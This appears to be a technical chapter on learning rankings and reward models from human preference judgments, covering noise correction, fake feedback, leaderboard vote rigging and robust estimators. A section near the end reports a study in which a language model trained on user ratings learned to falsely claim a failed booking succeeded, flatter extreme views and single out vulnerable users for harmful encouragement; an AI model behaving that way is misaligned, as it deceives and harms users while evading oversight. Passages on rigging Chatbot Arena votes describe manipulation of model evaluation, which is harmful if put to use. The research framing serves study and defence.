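The three-item graph shows how far a handful of judgments can pin down a weight. Suppose users prefer A to B 70% of the time, so the true w is 0.7. If n users give one judgment each and a share p of them choose A, the 95% interval for w is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

If 14 of 20 judgments favor item A over item B, the 95% confidence interval for the true share favoring A runs from 0.50 to 0.90, which is barely enough to tell which item users prefer. With 140 of 200, it runs from 0.64 to 0.76. Ordering two items takes more judgments the closer they are. About 20 are enough when the preference is 70 to 30, but about 380 are needed when it is 55 to 45.

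The formula assumes that every judgment comes from a different person. Suppose 20 users give ten judgments each, and three quarters of them pick A 90% of the time while the rest pick it 10% of the time. The interval then widens to about 0.54 to 0.86, and the 200 judgments give about as much precision as 33 judgments from separate users.

### How many rankings it takes to recover an order

Users can also rank a whole list at once. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, work out how many such rankings recover the true order. In their model every item has a fixed utility, and a person who ranks the items adds random noise to each utility and sorts by the result. The recovered order may swap two items only if their utilities differ by less than a tolerance g, and it may fail this test with probability at most δ.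 If V is an upper limit on the variance of the noise, the number of rankings needed grows as

(V / g²) · log(1/δ)

apart from constants and smaller factors. Halving the tolerance therefore quadruples the number. Adding items raises it only slowly, because a ranking of k items contains k(k − 1)/2 pairwise judgments. Alovisetti and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method can do much better.

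If users name only the best item, the number of judgments needed grows by a further factor of 1/P, where P is the chance that the least popular item comes first. If that item wins once in a hundred times, the factor is 100, because a program can place an item only by counting its wins. A single click per page is similar feedback, so even without position bias, clicks would provide little information about the order of weak results.

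These guarantees require many judgments. Under Luce's rule, the utilities of A and B are the logarithms of their walk scores. These utilities differ by 0.85, and the noise has a variance of 1.64. With that difference as the tolerance, the stopping rule of Alovisetti and colleagues would require about 3,400 judgments for 95% confidence. Yet A gets a majority 95% of the time with only 20 judgments. The stopping rule needs so many because it has to work for a broad class of noise distributions, and because the program may check the results after every judgment. An operator who accepts Luce's rule and fixes the number of judgments in advance needs far fewer.

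### Errors in both directions and errors in one

Now suppose that every user, whatever she prefers, gives the wrong answer with probability ε = 0.2. The expected share of judgments for A becomes

q = (1 − ε) · w + ε · (1 − w) = 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.62

Random errors multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the share of wrong answers. This reduces the lead from 0.20 to 0.12, but the expected order stays the same unless more than half of the answers are wrong. Determining the order now takes about 63 judgments instead of 20. With only 20 judgments, B comes out ahead in 9% of cases, compared with 2% without errors.

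| Judgments | Typical interval, no errors | Typical interval, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.41 to 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

The last interval does not contain the true value of 0.7. More judgments make the order more certain, but they also make the operator more confident in a weight that is too low.

In this graph, random errors pull the two weights towards equality, as noise in the links' features did in the tests of supervised random walks. They do this by pulling the judged items towards a tie, which doesn't always require equal weights. When q also cites C, A and B tie at w = 2/3. If the true w is 0.6, users prefer A to B 43% of the time, and random errors in 20% of judgments raise this to 46%. The fitted w then rises from 0.60 to 0.63, away from equal weights, but the order of A and B doesn't change.

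Errors that depend on the item, such as position bias, can reverse the order. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a model with a separate error rate for each direction. Suppose 70% of users prefer A, but A's title is cut off on small screens, so 30% of those users choose B by mistake, while users who prefer B make no mistakes. A's share of the judgments is then 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49, so B ranks above A. Only 21% of all judgments are wrong, almost the same as before, but they all count against A.

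With several weights, it matters whether errors change the ratios between them or only shrink them all by the same factor. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated errors whose rate depended on the features of the compared items. When the features followed a normal distribution, these errors preserved the ratios, just as random errors did. The ratios were harder to recover when the features were skewed, and at an error rate of 40% no method recovered them. This suggests that the ratios could also be hard to recover in citation graphs, where a few papers typically receive most of the citations.

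### What more judgments cannot settle

Some weights stay unknown no matter how many honest judgments the operator collects. Suppose q also links to an item D by a third edge type, "same conference", and users still compare only A and B. Their judgments fix the ratio of the citation weight to the author weight at 7 to 3, but the conference weight can take any value. Weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 rank D last, while weights of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.5 rank D first, and both sets fit the judgments equally well.

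A penalty for moving away from default weights lets the program choose between them. For each of two possible defaults, the table shows the weights that keep the ratio of 7 to 3 and have the smallest squared distance from that default.

| Default for cites, author, conference | Fitted weights | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.44, 0.19, 0.37 | A, D, B |
| ObjectRank's 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.64, 0.28, 0.08 | A, B, D |

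Both rankings come from the same judgments, so D's place depends entirely on the default. A Bayesian prior, which assigns a plausibility to each set of weights before anyone gives a judgment, has the same effect. When judgments bear on a weight, the default's influence on it fades as they accumulate. If the operator adds five imaginary judgments for A and five for B, the 14 to 6 split gives w = 0.63 instead of 0.70, but 140 to 60 gives 0.69. Judgments of A against B don't bear on the conference weight, so the default's influence on that weight stays the same however many of them there are.

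Two edge types that always occur together cause a similar problem. If every cited paper in the judged pairs also shares a keyword with the query, the judgments determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. The division matters once a paper has only one of the two links.

In ObjectRank's graph, a system can't learn the paper-to-author and author-to-paper weights separately if users judge only papers. If no restart lands on an author, these two weights affect the papers' scores only through their product, because any score that passes through an author crosses both types of link. Weights of 0.2 and 0.2 therefore give every paper the same score as weights of 0.4 and 0.1. The difference shows up only when users rank authors or search for an author's name.

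The operator can look for such gaps before collecting any judgments. Gradient descent already computes how each walk score changes with each weight, and from this she can calculate how the ratio of the two scores in each planned pair would change. If changing one weight, or several together, leaves all these ratios the same, she can't learn from judgments on those pairs whether to make that change.

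Negahban and colleagues fit a separate score for each item using a random walk over comparisons, which gives a unique set of scores only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Edge-type weights don't need such a chain, because judgments on two unrelated pairs of papers can inform the same citation weight.

### When there are more weights than judgments

In *Relevance Feedback Exploiting Query-Specific Document Manifolds*, Wang, Yilmaz and Szummer adjust a ranking with weights on up to 200 words, although a user typically judges ten documents or fewer. When they fitted the weights to five judged documents without any penalty, all five received exactly the scores the user had asked for, but the score of an irrelevant document that nobody had judged rose from −0.9 to 164.3.

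Their remedy is to start from an ordinary ranking and penalise the program for giving different adjustments to documents with similar words:

cost = Σ (adjustment − desired adjustment)² + μ · Σ similarity · (difference in adjustments)²

The first sum covers the judged documents and the second covers all pairs, including unjudged ones. The constant μ sets the penalty's strength. On two standard test collections, with the top five or ten documents as feedback, fitting with the penalty beat both the original ranking and fitting without it.

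In the published example, the penalty raised the scores of the five displayed unjudged documents by 0.49 to 0.54 and left their order unchanged. This is far better than a score of 164.3, but their order still comes from the original ranking, not from the user. Without an original ranking, the results were poor even with the penalty.

### Sharing judgments between queries and items

Ten queries with 20 judgments each give 200 judgments. If the same w is right for all ten queries, that is enough to narrow the interval to between 0.64 and 0.76. But if the right w is 0.9 for half of the queries and 0.5 for the rest, the pooled fit is still 0.7 with an equally narrow interval, even though 0.7 is wrong for every query.

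Another way to share judgments is to assume that linked items deserve similar ranks. *How Many Pairwise Preferences Do We Need to Rank A Graph Consistently?* (2018) shows that this reduces the number of random pairs needed to rank n items. Without the assumption, the number grows as n². With it, the number grows as n^(4/3) if the graph consists of separate, fully linked groups, and as n^(5/3) for random graphs and for graphs in which a few items have most of the links. For 1,000 items, ignoring constants, that means 1,000,000 pairs without the assumption, 10,000 with it for separate groups, and 100,000 with it for the other two kinds of graph. The reduction depends on links being a good guide to quality, so the assumption fails when, for example, a paper cites another to refute it.

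### Choosing which pairs to ask about

An operator who can ask only 20 questions should avoid pairs whose order doesn't depend on the weights, such as A and C in the graph with the second citation. A useful pair has nearly equal scores under the current weights, but the two scores come from different kinds of links.

Belmecheri, Aribi and colleagues use this idea in *Boosting the Learning for Ranking Patterns* to learn the weights of seven measures of how interesting a pattern in a dataset is. For each pair of patterns, they divide the difference in overall score by the sum of the differences in the seven measures, then ask about the pair with the smallest result. With 20 questions to simulated users, this usually gave better rankings than asking about random pairs. However, differences in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so the paper's worked example gives 0/0, not the stated 0. Summing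 absolute differences would fix this.

The experiments also swapped some of the simulated users' answers at random. As the share of swapped answers rose from 0 to 40%, the average correlation between the learned and the true ranking fell from 77% to 70% for the proposed method, AHPRank, and from 71% to 54% for RankingSVM, a standard method. AHPRank looks robust, but the test may have been easy. The best single measure for each dataset had an average correlation of 81% with the same simulated user. Although nobody would know in advance which measure is best, a method can evidently score well on this test without learning much from the answers.

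Choosing which pairs to ask users about also changes the mix of judgments. If the graph is too simple to fit everyone's preferences, this changes the fitted weight too.

### Correcting the loss for known errors

If the operator knows the error rate, she can undo its average effect. *Robust DPO* does this for direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss for a judgment that A is better than B:

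corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(A over B) − ε · loss(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

Under Luce's rule, if 62% of judgments favor A and the error rate ε is 0.2, the loss corrected for errors has its minimum at w = (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.7, the true value. At ε = 0.5 the denominator, 1 − 2ε, is 0, because judgments that are wrong half the time contain no information.

The correction repairs the weight but doesn't make the order any more certain. It widens the interval by the same factor as the lead, so 200 judgments now give an interval of 0.59 to 0.81, and settling the order still takes about 63 judgments. With little data, the correction can also give a weight above the maximum of 1. If 17 of 20 users choose A, the formula gives w = 0.65/0.6, or 1.08. The program then keeps lowering the loss by pushing w towards 1.

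Misestimating the error rate does limited harm if errors are equally common in both directions. If the operator assumes 20% and the truth is 10%, she gets w = 0.77 instead of 0.70, and A stays ahead. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves a similar result for yes-or-no rewards in reinforcement learning, where a wrong estimate rescales the update but leaves the basic correction intact. The mistake does more harm to a ranking if the errors are one-sided. With the truncated title, an operator who assumes 15% in each direction has the correct total of 30%, but she gets w = 0.49 and still puts B first.

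Error rates are hard to measure because different rates can produce the same split of judgments. If 62% of judgments favour A, w could be 0.62 with no errors, 0.7 with 20% errors or 0.8 with 30%. It could also be 0.3 with 80% errors, so *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) assumes that the rate is below one half. It fits the scores on one part of the comparisons and estimates the error rate on the rest. Pairs with a large difference in score are the most useful for this. If the Bradley–Terry model predicts that nearly all judgments will agree but one in five goes the other way, the likely explanation is error, though this inference depends on the model being accurate.

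Counting every disagreement as an error would overstate the error rate. *PLC-DPO* (2026) found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample from UltraFeedback with no added errors. Some of these labels are probably mistakes, but others may record a different taste.

A program can try to find the individual wrong judgments instead of using one error rate for all of them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of an error vary from one comparison to the next. *PLC-DPO* estimates that chance for every judgment during training. In a test with 20% of the labels reversed, its average estimate was 47% for reversed labels and 20% for the others. A randomly chosen reversed label had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unreversed one 73% of the time, which is better than guessing but leaves many mistakes unnoticed.

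*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tested such methods on errors in clear-cut comparisons. *PLC-DPO* detected nearly all of these errors, but it also flagged 14–18% of the correct judgments. The paper's own method, when configured to recover reversed labels, corrected between 27% and 85% of the errors, with higher rates for clearer comparisons, and 98–99% of its corrections were right. No method could undo errors on close calls, because if half of all users prefer A, a mistaken vote for B looks the same as a sincere one.

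### Weighting judgments by their source

Some sources of judgments are more reliable than others, and the operator may not know which. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted judgments to find out. Their program trains a reward model and measures its loss on the trusted set. For each training example, it then computes how that loss would have changed if the example had counted slightly more. It adjusts the examples' weights accordingly and trains again.

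The training data were 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models. On a separate test of science, mathematics and coding questions, the loss was 0.663 with equal weights and 0.557 with learned ones. Guessing gives 0.693, so the model with equal weights had learned almost nothing useful for these questions. In another test, the training data were mixed with 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. The program lowered the weights of these comparisons, which restored the reward model's performance in almost all the mixtures.

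They also ranked language models by the average reward of their answers and compared this ranking with the one from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.541 with equal weights and 0.565 with weights tuned to lower the ordinary loss. Tuning the weights for the rank correlation itself raised it to 0.625. Training the reward model directly on that correlation gave only 0.325.

Learned weights also made cheap labels from a language model more useful. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human label on 68% of comparisons. Adding 110,000 of its labels to 45,000 human ones improved on the human labels alone when the weights were learned, but not when all examples counted equally. In a simplified model, Driss and colleagues prove that a systematic labelling error remains however much data the source supplies, but that using the trusted set to select examples removes the error if enough of the examples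 are correct.

The method depends on the trusted set, which had 6,796 comparisons for the science questions and 3,000 for a second test on expert prompts. In some of the expert runs, the program overfitted the trusted set: its loss there kept falling after the loss on new comparisons had begun to rise. Dropping examples outright can also go wrong. When one standard selection method kept only the 10% of comparisons it rated best, the share in which people preferred the shorter answer rose from 40% to 81%, and the resulting reward model did far worse than guessing.

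An operator with only a few edge-type weights may not need this method. Suppose 100 desktop users split 70 to 30 for A, and 100 phone users, who see the truncated title, split 49 to 51. Pooling them gives w = 0.60. With 20 trusted judgments split 14 to 6, the interval of 0.50 to 0.90 barely excludes the phone users' 0.49, so the operator can hardly tell which group to believe. With 200 trusted judgments she could tell, but she could also fit w to those judgments alone. A reward model with hundreds of millions of parameters needs far more data than that, so sorting good sources from bad is more useful for training it.

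## When feedback is faked or steered to favour an item

Suppose 20 honest users have split 14 to 6 in favour of A over B. If B's owner then enters nine judgments for B, B leads 15 to 14. With 200 honest judgments, split 140 to 60, the owner needs to enter 81 to put B ahead.

### How many fake judgments it takes

If a share p of n honest judgments favours A, then A leads by pn − (1 − p)n = (2p − 1)n judgments. That many fakes for B produce a tie, and one more reverses the order. At the tie the data contain n + (2p − 1)n = 2pn judgments, so the fakes make up this share of all feedback:

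(2p − 1) / (2p)

| Honest preference for A | Fakes that reverse 20 judgments | Fakes that reverse 200 judgments | Share of all feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3 | 21 | 9% |
| 70% | 9 | 81 | 29% |
| 90% | 17 | 161 | 44% |

The share of feedback that must be fake to corrupt it is the same however much feedback there is, so sparse feedback takes fewer fakes to corrupt. One person can enter nine judgments in a few minutes, but entering 81,000 would take an organisation.

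Random errors by honest users make manipulation easier. If 20% of them answer wrongly, the expected split of 200 judgments is 124 to 76, and 49 fake judgments are enough to reverse the order instead of 81. Persuading honest users to switch takes fewer judgments than adding fake ones, because each switch takes one from A and gives one to B. Without the random errors, 41 switches would reverse the order.

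Correcting for random errors can increase the bias from fake feedback. Suppose B's owner enters 100 fake judgments in B's favour, so that A has 140 judgments out of 300, or 47%. The operator knows that a third of the data is bad but assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. Her corrected weight for A is (0.467 − 0.333)/0.333 = 0.40, which puts B further ahead than the raw tally did.

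In a graph-based ranking, fake judgments can push A below B even if none of them involve A. Take the graph in which q also cites C, and suppose honest users prefer A to B by 14 to 6, and C to B by the same margin. Both sets of judgments are used to fit the same w. A and C each get only half of w, so they tie with B at w = 2/3 instead of 0.5. If B's owner adds 17 judgments for B over C, the pooled tally is 28 for A or C and 29 for B. The fitted w is then 0.66, just under 2/3, and B passes both A and C. With free Bradley–Terry scores, A would have kept its lead over B. Sharing the weight raises the number of fakes needed from 9 to 17, but the operator can no longer protect A by watching only the judgments about A.

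### Fake clicks and what honest users get to see

Correcting clicks for position also increases the weight of fake clicks. At a propensity of 0.12, three fake clicks on an item far down the page outweigh 20 honest clicks on the top result.

Sellers have good reason to fake feedback. Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, cite a press report that some Amazon sellers pay $10,000 a month to firms that promise them top positions. They study a shop that keeps updating its ranking as clicks come in. Of the T users who visit, F are fake, and the shop can't tell which. A real user reads down from the top until she clicks the first product she finds acceptable or gives up. The shop wants to sort products by click probability, and its regret is the number of real clicks it loses compared with that order.

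A common way to learn such a ranking is to sort products by their upper confidence bound (UCB), the highest click probability that is still plausible given the data. This moves products with few views up the ranking, so the shop tries them out. The method works well with honest users, but Golrezaei and colleagues prove that on the order of (log T)² fake users can make it permanently rank the worse of two products first, so regret grows in proportion to T. When T is two million users, (ln T)² is only about 210, though the actual number of fake users needed also depends on a constant.

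This is far below the 29% in the table because the share formula assumes that honest judgments keep arriving whatever the fakes do. In an online shop, the ranking determines which products honest users see. When fakes make a bad product look good, the shop displays it and honest users soon correct the estimate, but a good product that fakes make look bad ranks so low that almost no honest users see it and correct its estimate.

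*Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) further lowers the number of rounds attackers must manipulate, to the order of log T, for two standard UCB methods. The attackers don't see anyone else's clicks. In tests based on film ratings, the program recommended three out of ten films in each of 500,000 rounds. The attackers won most of the recommendations for their chosen films by manipulating 11,265 rounds (2.3%) against a method that assumes users stop at the first click, and 12,811 rounds (2.6%) against one that models position bias. Because the number grows with log T, attacking a site with ten times as many rounds would take only about 18% more manipulated rounds, which is about a quarter of one percent of the total.

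These results are close to the worst case. The manipulation comes at the start, before the program has any honest clicks to compare it with, and a site with a year of data would be harder to manipulate. The attack also has to be well planned. Against the first method, a simpler attack with just as many manipulated rounds caused no lasting losses. Golrezaei and colleagues point out that when two products are nearly equal, less fake feedback is needed to reverse their order, but the reversal also harms users less.

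An operator avoids the feedback loop if she fits the edge-type weights once, to judgments on pairs she chose herself. If she refits them every week to clicks on her own results, the current ranking influences the clicks that set the next weights. Showing a few randomly chosen low-ranked items would give her some feedback that is less biased by that ranking.

### Learning more cautiously

Golrezaei and colleagues propose two methods that resist fake users. The first is for a shop that knows, or can estimate, how many there are. It widens the margin of error around each product's measured click rate to

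√(log(2nT/δ) / η) + F/η

where n is the number of products, η the number of users who have looked at this one, and δ a small permitted chance of failure. The first term covers bad luck and the second covers the most that F fakes could have shifted the rate. The program places one product permanently above another only when its worst plausible rate beats the other's best. With this margin, regret is at most on the order of log T + F, if we treat the number of products and the gaps between them as fixed.

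The same reasoning works for the example graph. Suppose the operator sees 140 judgments for A and 60 for B, and suspects that F of A's are fake. In the worst case, the honest split is 140 − F to 60. The 95% interval for A's share of the honest judgments then stays above 0.5 until F exceeds about 55. With 14 judgments to 6, she can't allow for any fakes, because the interval already starts at 0.50.

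The second method works when F is unknown. It runs about log₂ T learners in parallel and assigns each user to one of them at random. Each learner receives about half as many users as the one before, so the later learners meet hardly any fakes and reach reliable conclusions, but slowly. The program applies these conclusions to the busier learners and gives the later learners some of the busier learners' data. If a learner's conclusions form a cycle, with A above B and B above A, the program discards that learner. The guarantee is weaker, with regret on the order of F · log T.

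Golrezaei and colleagues simulated two million users and ten products, with about 20,000 fake users concentrated at the beginning. Real users looked only at the first four places, and the fake users promoted the sixth- and seventh-best products. The UCB method soon put those two among the first four and kept losing clicks until the end. Both cautious methods eventually found the right order, and the one that wasn't given the number of fake users did better than the one that was. However, the simulation used narrower margins than the proofs do, so it doesn't show how the versions with proven guarantees would perform.

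In the early rounds, both methods earned fewer clicks than UCB because they kept trying products whose order was still in doubt. If there had been no fakes, this caution would have brought no benefit. An operator who expects many fakes also needs many more views before she can rank anything, because doubling F doubles the number of views that the second term requires.

### Rigging a leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks language models by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to visitors' votes. A visitor sees two answers from unnamed models and picks the better one. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a motive to cheat.

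In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested how many rigged votes it would take to raise a model's ranking. They simulated adding these votes to about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, to avoid contaminating the real site. They had warned the site's operators in September 2024.

An attacker can promote a target model by voting for it whenever it appears, but this is slow because any one model takes part in only about 1% of comparisons. Min and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that gaining a single place takes more than 10,000 visits for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. Rigged votes on comparisons between other models also help, because Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another. If a rival just above the target loses to a third model, the rival's score falls and the target may pass it. Fake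 judgments between B and C moved A in the example graph in much the same way.

Casting 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1% of the total, only in the target model's own comparisons raised it by four places on average. Casting them across all comparisons raised it by about ten. Even when the target never appeared in the new comparisons, it gained five or six places. Another 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. Min and colleagues report that in some cases hundreds of votes were enough to move a model up.

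Such a small share can work because adjacent models on a leaderboard are nearly tied. If users prefer one model to the next 51% of the time, the share formula gives 2%. Most of the moves were in the lower half of the table, where a few places matter little to anyone choosing a model. First place would probably be harder to win, at least where the leader is well ahead.

Hiding the models' names gives only limited protection. Min and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell which of 25 models had written an answer about 79% of the time, using only the answer itself. They also ran a more realistic simulation with these 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and imperfect recognition. The model being promoted rose by about five places on average when the manipulator had the full voting record, and by about three when the manipulator had only the public scores.

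### Annotators who misreport

Developers can also unknowingly buy poisoned judgments. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) cite several studies of attacks on preference data and warn that corrupted labels can steer language models towards biased or harmful answers. Unlike someone who poisons data to do damage, an annotator may misreport simply because she wants the model to share her views.

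Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether a training method can remove annotators' incentive to misreport their preferences. They assume that each of k annotators has their own reward, a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and that the developer wants to maximise the average reward across annotators. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

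Two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are vulnerable to dishonest feedback. With one, a single annotator can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating her interest in a feature that nobody else cares about. The other, ordinary pooled fitting, has a similar weakness because it ranks answers by their Borda count. An annotator who likes answer A best and sees answer C as its main competitor has a reason to rank C last, even below answers she thinks are poor.

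Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method (one where no annotator gains by misreporting) achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. With 100 annotators, that is 1%. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which says that a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one particular voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options. If the method follows one annotator, the rest may want the opposite, and if it chooses between two fixed options, both may be worthless.

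This worst case arises only when there are three or more options. If there are only two, A and B, a majority vote on which should come first is already strategyproof, because voting for A never helps B.

A median gets around the theorem in some situations. Suppose five users want w to be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Both the mean and the median are 0.7. If the first user claims to want 0, the mean falls to 0.6, closer to the 0.5 she wants, but the median stays at 0.7. She can move the median only by reporting a value above 0.7, which takes it further from 0.5.

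Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to reward models. Their method fits each annotator's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and picks the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic weights the data allow. It is only approximately strategyproof, because each annotator's fit contains some error. With k annotators, n comparisons from each and d features, the amount an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The loss compared with the best behaviour is on the order of √(d/k) + k · √(d/n), leaving out factors for how well the data cover the relevant answers.

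The second term grows with the number of annotators, so the limit stays the same only if each annotator does more work. Doubling k requires quadrupling n. The proof also requires that the system can vary every feature independently, which is hard for a language model because it can't easily make an answer both shorter and more detailed.

A median can also give a minority no influence. If three quarters of users want w = 0.9 and the rest want 0.1, the mean is 0.7 but the median is 0.9, the same as if the minority had not answered. Fake accounts can still shift the median, because it counts accounts rather than people. Adding three fake accounts that each ask for w = 0 to the five honest users would pull the mean below 0.5. Pulling the median below 0.5 would take five, which is better but still weak protection on a site with free registration.

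### When the scored system earns its own approval

Feedback can go wrong even when nobody cheats. If a developer trains a language model directly on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, users are rating text that the model wrote, and the model, unlike a citation, can raise its ratings by flattering them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

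In one setting, the model was supposed to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error. Simulated users could not see the tool, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users asked about political issues, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

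In therapy-style conversations, the researchers made some users vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. The most worrying result was that even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from their background and encourage those habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

In a ranking with one set of weights for all users, making 2% of the feedback fake would move w from 0.7 to about 0.69. A language model can behave differently with each user, so the other 98% of feedback doesn't protect the vulnerable users, whose feedback all favoured the wrong behaviour. Giving each user separate edge-type weights carries some of the same risk, because the user's own clicks are the only evidence for those weights. However, a ranking can only reorder existing items.

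Faking or steering feedback resembles over-optimizing a reward model, except that the error is in people's ratings themselves, so a more accurate model of those ratings would not fix it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some settings the trained model manipulated users in subtler ways. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

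It is unclear how far this applies to real users. The simulated users' descriptions strongly suggested that they were gullible or dependent, and real people seldom say this about themselves. Williams and colleagues also call one of their four settings unrealistic. But a deployed assistant may have months of conversation with a user, which could reveal just as much.

### Limits and filters

The simplest defence is to limit how many judgments each account can give. If the limit is one judgment per account, B's owner needs nine accounts instead of one to reverse the 14 to 6 split.

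Limiting the number of judgments counted per user also discards honest feedback. The 20 users from the previous section gave ten judgments each, most of them favouring A and the rest B. A limit of one discards 180 of their 200 judgments, but the interval for w widens only from 0.54–0.86 to 0.50–0.90, because these users mostly repeated themselves. The loss would be much greater if everyone had the same tastes, because another judgment from the same user would then be as informative as one from a new user.

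Such limits fail against people who open many accounts, as Yan and Van Roy (2008) point out in *Reputation Markets*. Limiting votes per internet address is stricter, but a whole university may share one address. Min and colleagues think daily limits per address would stop schemes that need more than 10,000 votes. Schemes that need only hundreds are harder to stop this way.

An operator can also look for suspicious voters. In Min and colleagues' simulations, suspending accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the crudest scheme. A statistical test that compared each account's votes with normal behaviour detected some of the better schemes. But manipulators who mixed in ordinary votes lowered the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of their gain.

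The last filter that Min and colleagues tried ignores which account cast a vote. If past votes imply that one model should beat another more than 70% of the time, the filter discards any vote for the weaker one. This cut the target's rise from about ten places to six or seven. But the filter can do a lot of harm even when nobody is gaming the votes. If users honestly prefer A 72% of the time, it discards every vote for B, and the fitted w goes to 1. It would also keep an item that has improved from rising.

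### Influence earned by accuracy

An operator can give more weight to people who have been right before, instead of excluding accounts. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan in which annotators give feedback one after another. The program averages their feedback, works out over time who is most accurate, and shifts weight towards that person, so an annotator who lies loses influence. Hao and Duan assume that annotators care only about the estimated reward, but Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about what the system ends up doing.

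This defence suits a small team of regular annotators better than a search engine. Most search users give too few judgments to earn any influence, so the operator would learn mainly from a few heavy users. If she measures accuracy by agreement with the majority, she also penalises honest people with unusual tastes. In the example with two groups, a user who picks B 90% of the time looks like one of the fake accounts run by B's owner, and reducing that user's influence moves w from 0.7 towards 0.9. A patient manipulator can pass the test by judging other items honestly and lying only about his own.

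### Estimators that tolerate corruption

Some fitting methods come with a guarantee even if an attacker who has seen all the data rewrites a share ε of it. Nika and colleagues prove such guarantees for several agents, such as self-driving cars, that learn from human preferences how to act together. Their measure of error is how much the agents could still gain by each changing its behaviour alone. With m comparisons, and leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is at most

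ε + 1/√m

if the data cover every relevant kind of behaviour. If the data cover only a stable joint behaviour and the ways in which one agent could depart from it, the first term becomes √ε. More honest data shrink the second term, but the first remains unless the share of corrupted data falls. Reducing that share from 4% to 1% divides the first term by about four with full coverage and by two without it.

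With full coverage, they estimate the rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits the model after leaving out the share ε of judgments that agree with it least. This can fail badly in the three-item graph. After B's owner has added nine fakes, the tally is 14 to 15. The operator knows that nine judgments are false, but not which ones. The program can drop nine of B's judgments and get 14 to 6, or nine of A's and get 5 to 15. It drops A's because the more lopsided split has a higher likelihood, and w falls to 0.25. The guarantee still holds, because it limits the error only in relation to ε, which is 31% here.

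Trimming works better when judgments on many pairs depend on the same few weights. If citations predict what users prefer in a thousand pairs, a cluster of judgments that contradict this pattern stands out. This requires plenty of data and a model that describes honest users well. Otherwise, the program drops honest users whose preferences the model can't express.

Nika and colleagues' first two methods are also too slow for all but small problems. The researchers propose a faster method, but it achieves only a weaker kind of stability among the agents.

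### Payments for accurate feedback

The defences so far try to limit what a manipulator can do, but payments can also make manipulation cost them money. Yan and Van Roy describe a scheme by Bhattacharjee and Goel that shares an item's revenue with users so that anyone who notices a wrong ranking can profit by correcting it.

Suppose fake feedback has pushed w from 0.7 to 0.5 in the example graph, and the operator lets users bet by selling a contract, priced at w, that pays 1 if a randomly chosen honest user later prefers A. The contract costs 0.5 and is worth 0.7 on average, so informed users buy it and the price rises. To hold the price down, B's owner has to keep selling contracts at a loss.

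Yan and Van Roy analyse a market in which a contract pays an item's future advertising revenue per view, and the contract's price serves as the item's reputation. Users can pay c to learn more about the item's quality. A manipulator profits from a distorted reputation, and other users don't know which way he wants to push it. In equilibrium, the typical error of the reputation is e^(ac) times that of an informed user's estimate, where a measures how much users dislike risk. If ac is 0.1, the error is about 11% larger. If information is free, the distortion disappears.

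The error doesn't depend on how unsure users are about the manipulator's aims, because when users doubt the price more, more of them have a reason to pay for information, which offsets the doubt. If the price follows the observable part of quality closely enough (a correlation above 0.71), the manipulator's trades lose money to the other users on average. Opening more accounts doesn't help him, because only the total amount he trades affects the price.

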